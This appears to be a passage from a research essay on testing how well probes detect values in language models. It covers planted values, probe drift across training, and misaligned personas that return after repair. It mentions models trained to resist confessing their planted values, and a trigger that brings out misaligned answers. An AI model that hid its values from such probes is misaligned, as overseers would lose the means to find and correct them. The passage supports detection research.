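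Planted values can also be harder to find than natural ones. A probe set that misses a planted value such as defending the dignity of furniture may have no important gap, because few developers would produce that value by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing their planted values, and a model might not resist confessing a natural one. Recall could be higher or lower on planted values than on natural ones. No study has measured the difference, because that would require a list of a model's natural values.

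Faults that developers have already explained are a partial substitute. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training data consistent with this explanation, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated replies. A developer could keep old versions with such faults and run each new probe set on them. These faults arose naturally, but they are a biased sample because they include only those that someone noticed and explained.

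### Why the test has to be repeated

A recall figure applies to one version of a model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo-3-7B's initial training, and these could still steer the finished assistant. But they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of initial training, so the span of the early directions would contain about 9 percent of the later ones' squared length. Most of the change happened early, so a late round of training is less likely to turn a direction as far.

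The usual readings along a direction can change even if the direction doesn't. Suppose a probe flags any text that reads more than two standard deviations above the average, which is about 2 percent of ordinary texts. If further training raises all the readings by one standard deviation, the probe will flag 16 percent of them. If training lowers the readings by the same amount, the probe may no longer flag texts that express the value it is supposed to detect.

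Different stages of training also change different traits. In OLMo-3, training on example conversations reduced only impoliteness, while training on preferences between replies reduced evil and sycophancy. A new stage may also add new values.

Some tools need less repeated work than others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model explained nearly as much variance in lightly fine-tuned versions of that model as in the original. This doesn't show that the autoencoder can describe a value added by the fine-tuning, since a rare value contributes little to the variance.

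Training meant to remove a bad value needs the most careful test. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5 7B away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent. Nadaf edited a model's weights to clear the persona subspace, but the same amount of steering still brought the behaviour back. The edited model also shifted towards misaligned answers when a prompt contained a trigger. After a repair, a researcher should refit the probes, repeat the planting test on the repaired model, and include prompts that used to bring out the bad behaviour.
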